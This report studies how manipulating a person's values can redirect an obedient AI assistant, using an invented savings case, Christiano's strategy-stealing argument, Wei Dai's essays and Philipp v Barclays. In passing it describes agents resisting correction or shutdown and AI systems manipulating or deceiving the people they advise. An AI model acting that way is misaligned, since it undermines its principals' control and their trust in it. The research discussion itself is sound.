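# When manipulation changes the values of the person an AI assistant serves

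## How an assistant can be turned by changing the person it serves

An AI assistant is a program that acts for a person, called its principal. It reads their mail, books their travel, pays their bills and, if they allow it, manages their money. Much of AI safety research deals with assistants that pursue something other than what the principal wants, or that an outsider breaks into and redirects. This report covers a different failure, in which someone manipulates the principal into wanting something new and the assistant, built to do what its principal wants, serves the new want. This can happen even when the assistant has no defect and nobody has broken into it. A captured principal is a person whose own values have been changed by manipulation, so that they sincerely want what the manipulator wanted them to want.

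People also change their values for good reasons, and from the outside these changes can look like the result of manipulation. An assistant that treated every change as manipulation would hold people to values they had given up.

### Alignment and corrigibility

An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its principal wants it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its competence. An assistant that books an aisle seat because it wrongly believes its principal prefers one is mistaken but still aligned. The definition also places no condition on how the principal came to have her preferences.

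Corrigibility is an AI's readiness to let its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) because they expected AIs to resist correction by default. An agent that maximizes some measure of value, U, will usually score higher on U if it keeps maximizing U, so it has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U, even when it understands that they meant to give it a different goal all along. In their example, an agent built to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans has an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

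A corrigible agent, in their account, meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new subsystems. All four conditions concern the agent's own conduct, so an outsider who manipulates the programmers does not violate any of them. If the agent then accepts the correction those programmers ask for, it has behaved as specified.

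Later definitions leave the same gap. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", which again restrains only the agent. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, calls goals corrigible when they allow changes "requested through designated channels". A designated channel is a good defence against a thief with a stolen password, but it offers no protection when the authorised person asks for what a manipulator has taught her to want.

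Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) comes closer to a defence. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, widens the idea of corrigibility to include keeping the user informed, helping her make better decisions and clarify her preferences, and leaving her in effective control. Such an assistant could warn its user while she was being manipulated. But in this account the agent switches off at the press of a button because "that's what the overseer prefers", and it does these other things for the same reason. It would therefore stop warning her if the manipulation made her no longer want the warnings.

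### Manipulation, beliefs and values

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of giving them reasons they could assess. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do something she does not plan to do and has run out of reasons to offer her. He can still charm her, nag her, exaggerate, play on her fears, threaten to withdraw his friendship, or make her doubt her own judgment until she relies on his.

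The entry sorts theories of what these tactics have in common into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. All of them face counterexamples. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target can hardly fail to notice. Defining it as any non-rational influence would make dressing well for an interview manipulative. Trickery theories fit Iago, who plants false suspicions in Othello, but not emotional blackmail, which can work without any false beliefs. Pressure theories cover emotional blackmail but not pure misdirection. Some philosophers simply define manipulation as "trickery or pressure". This is a practical problem for anyone designing an assistant, because a rule such as "disregard wishes that manipulation produced" requires a test for manipulation, and no agreed test exists.

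The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes these everyday tactics from global manipulation, which reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. Philosophers usually imagine global manipulation as brain engineering, brainwashing or radical indoctrination. The encyclopedia notes that few people have explored how the two connect. The case of a captured principal may well fall between them, since ordinary tactics, used for long enough, can change much of what someone cares about.

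The later cases also require distinguishing a change of belief from a change of value. A value is something a person ultimately cares about, and evidence can't refute it the way it can refute a belief about how things are. Most everyday wants depend on both. For example, a woman wants to buy a fund because she believes it is safe and cares about having a secure old age. If she lost either the belief or the value, she would stop wanting the fund.

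*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences that shift because someone has learned something from those that shift because their values have changed. In the first case, an assistant can aim at what the person would prefer if they were better informed, and perhaps at what they would come to want if they thought harder. This method fails when values change through drift, deliberate choice or a transformative experience, because the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. Many such changes are harmless, as when people take up an art partly to become someone who appreciates it. Others are adaptations to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an assistant cannot tell the two kinds apart by considering what the person would prefer with better information.

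A rough way to tell which has changed is to imagine correcting every factual error the person holds. If the want collapses, it rested on a belief. If it survives, a value has probably moved. The test is not clean, since a devotion that began with false stories can outlive their exposure. (The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the similar phrase "value capture" for something else: in Nguyen (2024), *Value Capture*, it is the adoption of simplified outside standards, typically metrics such as step counts or rankings, as one's own values.)

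### Ana and her savings

The comparisons throughout use one invented case. Ana has 400,000 euros in savings and an assistant authorized to move the money. For years she has told it that the money is for her old age and that whatever is left goes to her daughter.

In version A, a man telephones Ana and offers her a bond that doesn't exist, claiming that a large bank guarantees it. She tells the assistant to put everything into it. Her values haven't changed, but she now has a false belief. The assistant can look for the issuer, find nothing and tell her so. If she refuses to listen, it is hard to decide whether the assistant should obey, but her goal is still clear. The purchase would defeat that goal, which she had before the call, has during it and would still have a year later.

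In version B, an acquaintance visits Ana every evening for a week to ask for a loan. He sulks when she hesitates and says a real friend would not make him beg. On Tuesday she orders the transfer to make him stop, and by Friday she regrets it. He wears her down without lying to her or changing her values. Delaying the transfer by a week would have saved the money, and nobody would have had to judge what Ana really cares about.

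*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, makes a related distinction in its coding rules. Coders record a distortion of values only when users regret values they took on through the conversation, not when users regret an action just because it turned out badly.

Version C takes most of a year. It starts in January, when a woman from Ana's choir invites her to a weekly supper. The hosts are kind to her and do not mention that they belong to a movement that wants her money.

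Over the spring, the suppers increase to four evenings a week. Ana's new friends teach her that doubt is a form of selfishness, and they are cold to her for a few days whenever she spends time with her old friends. She gives the movement fifty euros, then five hundred. She asks the assistant to cancel her theatre subscription, and later to hold back messages from her daughter until the evening. These requests are small and well within her rights, but the assistant also learns from them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalization happens continuously, and an assistant can update its model of the user with each interaction. By summer, the movement is already near the centre of the assistant's model of Ana.

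In September she tells it to transfer the whole 400,000 to the movement.

The assistant holds the transfer and contacts her through a second channel, because the sum is everything she has, she could not easily get it back, and the instruction contradicts years of earlier ones. Someone might have her password or be coercing her. She might have mistyped the amount, or believe something false about where the money is going. The assistant tells her that she will have nothing left for her old age or her daughter's inheritance, reports that former members have complained about the movement, and asks whether anyone has pressed her to do this.

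Ana is alone and answers calmly. She knows the amount and has read the complaints. She says she used to care a great deal about security, and that it now seems to her a small thing to have lived for. She is sincere. The assistant waits a week and asks again, and she gives the same answer.

Then it pays. If she goes on to tell it to discard any further warnings about the movement, it does that as well.

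The assistant stops resisting once Ana sincerely confirms the new instruction. Until then, the conflict with her old instructions was evidence that the new one might not express what she wanted. Her answers rule out the stolen password, the person in the room, the slip and the false belief, which leaves the explanation that she wants to give her money away. Her old instructions, which had been grounds for suspicion, are now a record of what she used to want.

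The assistant did not malfunction by its own standard. It was trying to do what Ana, its principal, wanted, which is all that intent alignment requires. It was also corrigible, even in Christiano's broad sense, because it accepted redirection from the right person, did not deceive her and kept her informed. An engineer reading the logs would find no intrusion and no bug. A stricter check on whether the wish was really Ana's would probably not have changed the outcome, because she would have passed it. Christiano's argument that persuasion captures an aligned AI depends on cases like this.

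Regret doesn't reveal the manipulation here either, though it did with the insistent acquaintance, because the captured Ana may not feel it for years, if ever. The coders in *Who's in Charge?* treat a change of view as genuine moral learning when the user has reflected on it, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. That is a sensible rule for telling learning from distortion in a transcript, but Ana would report the same feeling and could give a fair account of her reflections.

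### Which Ana has authority

If the assistant serves Ana as she is now, the manipulator gets what they want without tampering with the assistant. But serving any other version of her means disobeying her about her own money because the assistant has judged that her present wishes do not count.

The problem can arise without anyone intending harm. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It may be unclear whether the assistant should hold to her first request or respect her current one. In a second version, the assistant was trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned to soothe her worries about health because that works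 better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but her earlier self might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences have authority and legitimacy.

Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. Ana's assistant did neither, since it was the movement that changed her. To protect her, the assistant would need a further duty to resist illegitimate change that other people cause, and that duty conflicts with obedience.

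A similar case shows the drawback of such a duty. Suppose Ana had instead come to a religious order, read its critics, argued about it with her daughter all spring, lived there for the summer and then decided to give it everything. The assistant's records might look much the same, with new friends, no more theatre, growing gifts and a calm confirmation in September. Blocking this transfer would be lock-in, which means holding a person to one set of values after they have legitimately moved on. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences, which can substantially change what a person values and which an AI assistant mostly cannot know from the inside. An assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow.

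The paper's own model supports the same conclusion. Stronger anchoring to historical preferences lowered the modelled population's utility, and the suggested remedy is to update the AI's picture of the user faster. That would help the Ana who joined the order, but it would also mean that the assistant of the Ana who went to the weekly suppers followed her into the movement by about April.

An anchor is the version of a person whose values an assistant treats as authoritative, and there are several candidates:

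- The current Ana is the one who gives the instructions, and an assistant anchored to her has no defence once she has sincerely changed.
- The earlier Ana, as she was before the first supper, would keep the money from the movement, and from the religious order too.
- An earlier Ana could also claim this authority for herself through a self-binding directive, an instruction given in advance that tells others to override her later wishes in stated circumstances.
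- A combined Ana would follow the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal, which *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* takes up, that rational choice should weigh together the values of past, present and anticipated future selves.
- An idealized Ana is the woman she would be after fuller information and better reflection, under some procedure that somebody has to specify.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal answers to the question and find flaws in all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the combined Ana because nobody knows how to set the weights and because a person is more than a collection of moments. Instead of looking for the right set of preferences, they would align an assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would let a person's values grow in acceptable ways without manipulating or restricting them. In September, it would still have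 to decide whether Ana's change over the spring was growth.

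## Christiano's argument that persuasion captures an aligned AI

Ana's assistant moved one person's savings, and Paul Christiano worried about the same mechanism at the scale of a civilization. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he asks whether people with aligned AIs can compete successfully with AIs that pursue their own goals. He starts from a world in which humans control 99 percent of all resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1 percent. He then asks what must be true for humans to reasonably hope that about 99 percent of the future goes the way they want. Persuasion is one of the things that could defeat that hope.

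### What the assumption says

The hope is based on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. In it, the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gather influence as well as the AI can, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and the humans together keep their 99 percent. Influence in this argument is a fixed total, so one party's gain is another's loss.

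This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. For example, if the unaligned AI gets rich by running a shipping company, the humans' AIs can run shipping companies too. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs show that the second player can't have a winning strategy because the first player could adopt it. In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only paperclips. The two can behave identically until the end, when they have to decide how to use what they have gathered.

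Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. Money and control of a company are flexible, but a finished monument is not. Flexibility matters to Christiano because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. Until they do, an aligned AI can build up resources and keep them under its principal's control. In the comments under the essay, Christiano gives the example of a principal who wants the AI to make money and then make sure that the principal stays in control of the company and its profits.

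Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, objected there that "assumption" was a misleading word because it named something to work towards, not a premise from which to derive conclusions. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for particular arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name. Much of the essay lists ways the assumption might fail, two of which concern persuasion.

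### Changing what Paul wants

Christiano calls the first failure persuasion as fragility. Suppose an aligned AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants". An attacker who can't break into the AI or outcompete it can still try to change what Paul wants. If the attacker succeeds, the AI will use everything it has gathered for Paul to serve the new purpose, and will defend that purpose as competently as it defended the old one.

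Humans can't use this strategy against an unaligned AI with a fixed goal, because that AI serves no person whose mind they could change. Persuasion therefore breaks the symmetry in Taylor's argument, while trade and investment do not. Flexibility made the humans' influence valuable, but it also makes that influence vulnerable, because the humans have yet to decide what to use it for and can be persuaded.

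The second failure, asymmetric persuasion, arises because some values may be easier to spread than others, no matter who advocates them. Suppose two camps start with 50 units of influence each and have equally skilled advocates. Each year the first camp wins over 2 percent of the second, and the second wins over 1 percent of the first. The first camp's influence levels off at about 67 units. The second camp would lose ground even if it copied every technique its rival uses, because its values are harder to spread.

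Either problem can exist without the other. A manipulator could redirect Paul's AI by manipulating Paul even if all values were equally easy to spread. Even without manipulation, a flattering creed might still gain more followers than one that requires sacrifice. Asymmetric persuasion is also not always bad. A value may spread faster because people find better reasons for it, and people who hope for moral progress are hoping for this kind of asymmetry.

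Ana's movement exploited fragility. It probably also had an advantage, since few people invite others to supper to persuade them to keep their savings for old age.

### The transfer in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that a manipulator holds 1 unit of influence and other people hold 99, each with an aligned AI that does what its principal wants. The manipulator converts people who hold a tenth of that 99. This adds 9.9 units to the manipulator's cause, for a total of 10.9. The manipulator has taken no resources, and every convert still owns the same house, shares and assistant.

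Slow conversion has a similar effect if it goes on long enough. Suppose the manipulator converts 1 percent of the remaining holders each year and nobody converts back. After *t* years the cause has 100 − 99 × 0.99^*t* units, or about 10.5 after ten years, 23 after twenty-five and 40 after fifty. It passes half of all influence in the sixty-eighth year.

The result depends heavily on whether converts can leave. If 9 percent of them return to their old values each year, the cause levels off at 10.9 units, the same as after the single conversion of a tenth. A manipulator therefore gains a lot by keeping converts from leaving, and an obedient assistant can help, as Ana's did when it held back her daughter's messages.

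Better assistants also increase the influence a cause gains from each conversion. A convert acting alone may contribute little because he forgets, misses the deadline for selling the shares, or lets his sister talk him into waiting. If he brings the cause a fifth of his influence, converting a tenth of the 99 units yields about 2 units. If a capable assistant carries out his new wishes and brings the cause nine tenths of his influence, the same conversions yield about 8.9 units. The gain comes from the quality of the assistant, with no extra persuasion by the manipulator. Alignment is part of that quality, because an assistant that ignored its principal's wishes would ignore the new ones too.

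Persuasion can work even on people who don't intend to join anyone's cause. In the comments, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He thought this probably belonged on his list of failures too.

### Wei Dai's two problems

Dai had described the danger in 2018, a year before Christiano's essay, as two problems, both based on a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier that works well on ordinary photographs can fail on unfamiliar ones. An attacker can also fool it with an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly so that the classifier labels it as something absurd. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable than the classifier.

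In the first problem, aligned AIs unintentionally corrupt people's values. They might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up, or offer pleasures that some part of human motivation can't resist. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what someone most wants searches for the possibility that gets the strongest response, which is also how one would search for an adversarial example. If a user asks for a moral argument, the AI might produce one that is wrong but extremely convincing.

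In the second problem, people deliberately use their AIs to change other people's values. Dai thought attackers would have the advantage because their success is easy to measure. They can check whether the target has adopted the new values or started doing things that benefit the attackers, and an AI can learn from that signal. A defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and there is no agreed test for doing that.

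Dai saw a further advantage for people with simple values. Someone who is sure they want only to maximize the glory of a god can tell an AI to block every message that might change that goal. They lose nothing by their own standards, because they don't think they have anything left to learn about what matters. Someone with complicated values who is unsure about some of them can't give that order, since a blocked message might contain an argument that would improve their view. In a long contest, the first person can win converts without risking conversion, so the second person's openness to reasons, normally a virtue, becomes a weakness. People who aren't fanatics can also have an incentive to manipulate. Dai admitted to perhaps being willing to manipulate people whose values were very likely wrong, especially if they were trying to do the same in return.

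One objection was that people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly, and they often feel confused when an argument and an intuition disagree, which gives them a chance to stop. Dai accepted that this protects people from each other much of the time. But reasoning and intuition can fail in the same direction, as they do when someone wants a conclusion to be true. Cults already get past this safeguard, and Dai doubted that it would work against a much stronger persuader.

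A deeper objection is that if a person's values are themselves the standard, it is hard to say what they could get wrong, whereas a classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the facts about the picture. Dai had no formal answer, only the intuition that people's value judgments make sense within a limited range of situations and are more or less random outside it, so an AI shouldn't treat judgments made outside that range as what the person really values. This helps with strange technologies and superhuman arguments, but less with Ana, whose suppers and friendships were well within the ordinary range.

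Dai made a related objection to the strategy-stealing assumption itself. Human principals make mistakes, and Dai argued that an AI that respects those mistakes because it is corrigible will do worse than one that understands its principal's goals and pursues them directly, especially when unaligned AIs can exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that he meant the principal's preferences on reflection rather than whatever the principal says, so the dispute becomes one about idealized preferences.

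### Isolation and what it costs

If persuasion is treated as a form of human fragility, Christiano's remedy is isolation. People could talk to others only in tightly controlled settings that keep the risk of manipulation low. This would work in principle, and in one respect it is easier than protecting human bodies from attack, since a manipulator has to get a message through. But people might refuse to live that way, because they may accept walls and guards against physical danger much more readily than losing contact with each other.

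They would also have good reasons to refuse. In a later essay (2021), Christiano lists what people get from talking with others while they work out what they want. They settle conflicts, learn from experiences they haven't had, hear the case for a view from someone who takes it seriously, and have company that keeps them sane. The same conversations give a manipulator a chance to influence them, so a filter can't remove the danger without also removing some of the benefits. Christiano wrote that he didn't think intent alignment addresses the problem and wasn't sure any clean answer exists.

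One of Christiano's suggestions was that groups could separate, think for a very long time and then meet again. But when they met, each group would have to wonder whether the other had spent the interval preparing to manipulate it. Small groups whose members trust each other might think well under these conditions but have no way to pass on what they learned.

Isolation also protects whatever values a person has when the isolation begins. If Ana's assistant had started screening her contacts in January, it would have kept out the woman from the choir, and perhaps a friend who wanted to tell her about a religious order. If it had started screening them in August, it would have kept out her daughter. The movement was also isolating her. An assistant therefore can't use isolation as a neutral safety measure while it decides whether to protect Ana's earlier or later values.

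Some people would also be worse off without outside pressure. Christiano noted that competition currently weeds out some dysfunctional beliefs, and that a fully protected community might keep its errors until it happened to abandon them. In the discussion that followed, Dai guessed that humanity would lose well over half of the future's potential value because people fail to think properly about what they want, including people who fall for bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock those ideas in. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10 percent from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10 percent from harder ones. Both are personal estimates without supporting data. Christiano thought the ability to lock in a poor view was the main source of the avoidable losses, and he was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. Such a restriction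 would limit both the captured Ana, who wants all warnings discarded, and the earlier Ana, if she wanted to bind her later self.

### Drift between generations

Children don't fully inherit their parents' values, and over a few centuries the changes can be enormous. By the arithmetic above, this would look like a catastrophe for the parents, because their influence passes to people who want something else. Christiano worries about it much less than about manipulation. He explains in his 2021 essay that the kind of moral change people know best and trust most consists of people talking, thinking, gradually refining their norms and raising new generations. He wants that process to continue, so he can't also demand that it leave everyone's values unchanged.

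Christiano's reason for accepting ordinary drift in values does not apply to engineered change, even when the amount of change is the same, because the process is different. Ordinary drift is slow, and many people push it in different directions for reasons of their own. Parents can argue with their children, and grandchildren can go back to what their parents rejected. A manipulator who converts 1 percent of people a year pushes them all towards one goal, chosen because it serves the manipulator, and has a motive to make it hard for them to change back.

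The line between them is not sharp, though. Abolitionists set out to change what the next generation cared about, and they did it largely with reasons people could assess, so a planned change can be legitimate. Unplanned changes can also be unhealthy. Dai argued in reply to Christiano that people adopt beliefs partly as signals, as they do clothes, and that standards of reasoning can therefore drift like fashions. New media can also disrupt those standards without anyone intending it. An assistant that accepted every unplanned change and resisted every planned one would wrongly oppose the abolitionists.

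### The argument since 2019

Carlsmith has since listed persuasion asymmetries among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and concluded that the assumption may well be false in important ways. He distinguishes these failures from arms races, in which everyone would prefer fewer weapons and so has a reason to agree to limits. When competition favours certain values, the people who hold them have no such reason. Persuasion can be either kind of problem. Two groups that fear each other's manipulation could both gain from a truce, but a movement whose creed spreads easily would lose its main advantage by agreeing to one, so it would have to be constrained against its will. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of constraint on the most aggressive value systems, and he warns that the power to impose it could bring stagnation or totalitarian rule.

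*Convergence and Compromise*, an August 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the possibility of ideas so potent that merely considering them makes a person likely to adopt them. Such ideas might also discourage further change, so that nobody who adopts them later abandons them. In the illustration above, the conversion rate would be high and the return rate zero. The essay gives no example, and its point is mainly about non-moral beliefs. Dai's November 2025 list of neglected problems, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

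Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, that AI shifted political attitudes more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, although its average effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months. An attitude to a policy is not a value. The conversions in the fifty-year calculation are also permanent, whereas most of this effect faded, so a persuader would have to repeat the persuasion to maintain it.

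The paper's discussion bears more directly on Christiano's symmetry. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever can deploy the most persuasive systems could gain influence. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A group can copy a rival's strategy only if its own AI will carry it out. The researchers also see limits, since a persuasive AI still has to reach its target through platforms that check who is sending messages. The conversations in their experiments, which had a median length of 14 minutes, are also hard to reproduce with unpaid participants.

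An AI that people already consult every day has less trouble reaching them. Some AI safety writers argued in early 2026 that powerful AIs would persuade mainly through accumulated trust. A politician whose AI adviser has been right about a dozen surprising things has little reason to check its next claim, particularly if the same AI summarizes the reports and supplies the counterarguments. A sceptic replied that human technical advisers also have agendas and democracies have survived them. That comparison is weaker for an adviser that controls most of what the politician reads. A rival AI might expose the deception, but it would first have to reach the politician, who would then have to decide which AI to believe.

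## Philipp v Barclays: a bank that obeyed a deceived customer

When a bank makes a payment, it acts as its customer's agent, much as Ana's assistant acts for her. English courts have therefore had to decide what a bank should do when someone has misled the customer. The leading case concerns Fiona Philipp, a music teacher who told Barclays in March 2018 to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. A fraudster had deceived her without changing her values, as the seller of the false bond deceived Ana in version A.

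### The fraud

Russen (2021), the High Court judge who first heard *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, took the facts largely from notes that Mrs Philipp and her husband Robin, a retired physician, wrote for the police. In February 2018 Dr Philipp rang what he thought was the fraud department of his own bank, HSBC, and reached a man calling himself Jonathan Watts. Watts claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, alongside the National Crime Agency. He said that staff at HSBC and at Tilney, the firm that held Dr Philipp's investments, were committing fraud, and that the couple should move their money to "safe accounts" and help catch the culprits. When Dr Philipp hesitated, an accomplice phoned to vouch for Watts, and the agency's real number appeared on the screen.

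On 5 March a detective, Mandy Claridge, came to the house and told the Philipps she believed they were victims of fraud. Watts had phoned minutes earlier to warn them that local police might contact them and must not hear about his investigation. He stayed on the line and listened while they told her they did not want to discuss it. The same day, Dr Philipp had £950,000 transferred from Tilney to his wife's account at Barclays.

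Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch on 10 March and ordered a payment of £400,000 to a company called Lambi Petroleum. Her husband told the cashier that he had dealt with the company before, a lie Watts had given him. When Barclays later telephoned to ask whether she wanted to go ahead, she said yes while Watts listened in on her husband's mobile. On 13 March she ordered a second payment, of £300,000 to another company, and confirmed that too. The two payments took most of the couple's life savings.

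For payments above £10,000, Barclays gave its staff a script saying that no bank or police force would ever ask a customer to move money to a "safe account". This described Mrs Philipp's situation exactly. Barclays says its staff went through the checks with her, but she says nobody asked her any such questions.

Claridge returned on 15 March, but the Philipps did not invite her in. The next day the police contacted Barclays, which froze the account. Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000 on 19 March, and when the branch refused, she rang the bank's fraud department and said that her husband needed the money for an urgent contract. A close friend told Dr Philipp that it was a scam. Another, who had known him for 33 years, had never seen him so angry and found him convinced that he was doing the right thing. The couple accepted the truth only after Claridge's third visit, on 26 March.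 Mrs Philipp reported the fraud to Barclays the next day.

### The Quincecare duty

Mrs Philipp sued Barclays for the £700,000. She argued that a bank must hold back a payment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. Barclays asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that no such duty existed whatever the facts. Judge Russen agreed in January 2021, the Court of Appeal disagreed in March 2022, and on 12 July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the bank on the main claim. No court decided what the branch staff had asked her.

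Her argument rested on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a 1988 case. Barclays had lent a company money to buy four chemist's shops. The company's chairman had authority to give payment orders, and he used it to send the money abroad and keep it. The judge, Steyn, held that a bank must not carry out an order while it has reasonable grounds for believing that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. Barclays had no such grounds, so it won, but the rule became known as the Quincecare duty. In the later cases that applied it, the suspect order again came from someone acting for the customer, such as a director or a partner in a law firm, whereas Mrs Philipp had given her orders herself.

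### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Leggatt (2023) wrote the Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* and began with the contract between bank and customer. If the account holds enough money and the order is clear, the bank must pay promptly. It is not the bank's place to ask whether the payment is wise. The bank must also use reasonable care and skill, but only where the order leaves something open. For example, one customer's telegram stopping a cheque gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. A careful bank might need to ask which cheque he meant. In Leggatt's view, a duty to carry out orders carefully can't require the bank to refuse them.

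Leggatt therefore thought that Steyn had reached the right result for the wrong reason. Steyn had treated the chairman's order as valid and then weighed the smooth running of banks against the prevention of fraud. Leggatt held that the order was never valid, because nobody who appoints an agent authorizes that agent to defraud them. A bank can usually rely on an agent's apparent authority, but not when there are signs of dishonesty that would make a reasonable banker ask whether the customer really authorized the payment. Mrs Philipp had given the orders in person and confirmed them by telephone, so Barclays had nothing left to verify.

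Her lawyers replied that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Leggatt answered that a desire based on a mistaken belief is as real as any other. The deception gave her a claim against the fraudster, but her instruction to the bank remained valid.

Leggatt discussed a possible exception from a 1978 Australian case. Under it, a bank should not make a payment when a reasonable banker would know that the customer would not want it made if she knew what the bank knew. The Supreme Court left open whether this is English law, because it would not have helped Mrs Philipp. She knew how much she was sending, where it was going and that she had never dealt with the companies before. Barclays first learned something she didn't know when the police contacted it on 16 March, after both payments had gone.

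A term in Barclays' contract allowed but did not require the bank to refuse payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud. Barclays relied on this term when it blocked the third transfer. Leggatt added that without it, Mrs Philipp could potentially have sued the bank if its refusal had cost her money.

One part of her claim survived. Barclays did not try to recall the payments until 31 May, about two months after she reported the fraud, and the court held that deciding whether the bank should have acted sooner required a fuller look at the facts. Leggatt thought an earlier attempt would have had only a slim chance of recovering anything.

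### The case for the duty, and the case against it

The Court of Appeal had taken the opposite view. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, Birss (2022), with two other judges agreeing, asked what should happen if a bank knew for certain that a fraudster was behind the order. Barclays had to argue that its only duty to the customer would still be to pay, although its regulatory obligations would stop the payment in practice. Birss rejected this. If a bank that knows about the fraud is liable for paying, it remains only to decide how much less than certainty is enough, and the court in *Quincecare* had already set the threshold at reasonable grounds for belief. That reasoning applies whoever gives the order. The duty exists to protect the customer, who loses the same money whether the fraudster is her own agent or a stranger on the telephone.

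Barclays also argued that banks could not operate such a duty across the huge number of payments they make daily. Birss replied that the duty requires a bank to notice only what an ordinary prudent banker would. A music teacher was sending an unprecedented sum to a petroleum company in the Emirates, from a branch that was not her own, days after the money had reached her account. Even if that payment should have alarmed the bank, it doesn't follow that millions of small transfers should. The industry's voluntary codes on fraud were evidence that such checks were feasible.

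Birss's example of a bank that knows its customer is being deceived is hard to answer, and Leggatt partly accepted it. He wrote that if the police give a bank reliable information that the customer lacks, the bank may be right to hold the payment until it has told her and asked whether she still wants to go ahead. The remaining disagreement is about what counts as knowing something the customer doesn't. Mrs Philipp knew each of the suspicious facts, but she may not have known what they meant together. A bank that has seen thousands of frauds can recognize a pattern that a customer facing her first can't. The weakest point in the ruling is that Leggatt compares the facts each side has but gives no weight to the bank's experience in interpreting them.

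The best argument for the ruling is that it lets people spend their own money without persuading a bank that they have good reasons. If banks were liable for paying too readily, they would have a motive to obstruct any large and unusual payment, including a deposit on a house abroad or a gift to a monastery. Leggatt also argued that courts are badly placed to decide who should bear the losses from fraud, because each case is a single dispute between two parties. Legislators can consult widely, compare costs, and set limits and exceptions that a court could not derive from legal principle.

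Barclays also argued in its defence that the Philipps were so thoroughly deceived that they would have gone ahead whatever the bank asked them. Russen would have left that question for a trial. A good deal of evidence supports the bank. The couple had turned away a detective and lied to a cashier. On 19 March, the block on the account saved £250,000 but didn't change Mrs Philipp's mind, and she rang the fraud department to argue against it.

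### What lawmakers did

Before the Supreme Court ruled, Parliament had passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the Payment Systems Regulator to make payment firms reimburse victims of this type of fraud. The Act became law on 29 June 2023. A separate change gave banks more time to investigate.

A bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed it to take longer if, by that deadline, it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the order resulted from fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police, and decide whether to pay. The delay can last until the end of the fourth business day after the bank received the order. The bank must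 tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what it needs from her, unless the law forbids this. It must also cover any interest and charges she incurs because of the delay.

Mrs Philipp gave her first order on a Saturday, so Barclays could not treat it as received until the next business day, Monday 12 March. A hold of the maximum length would have kept the £400,000 in her account until the end of Friday 16 March, the day the police contacted the bank. She would not have changed her mind by then, but the bank would have had new information from someone other than her.

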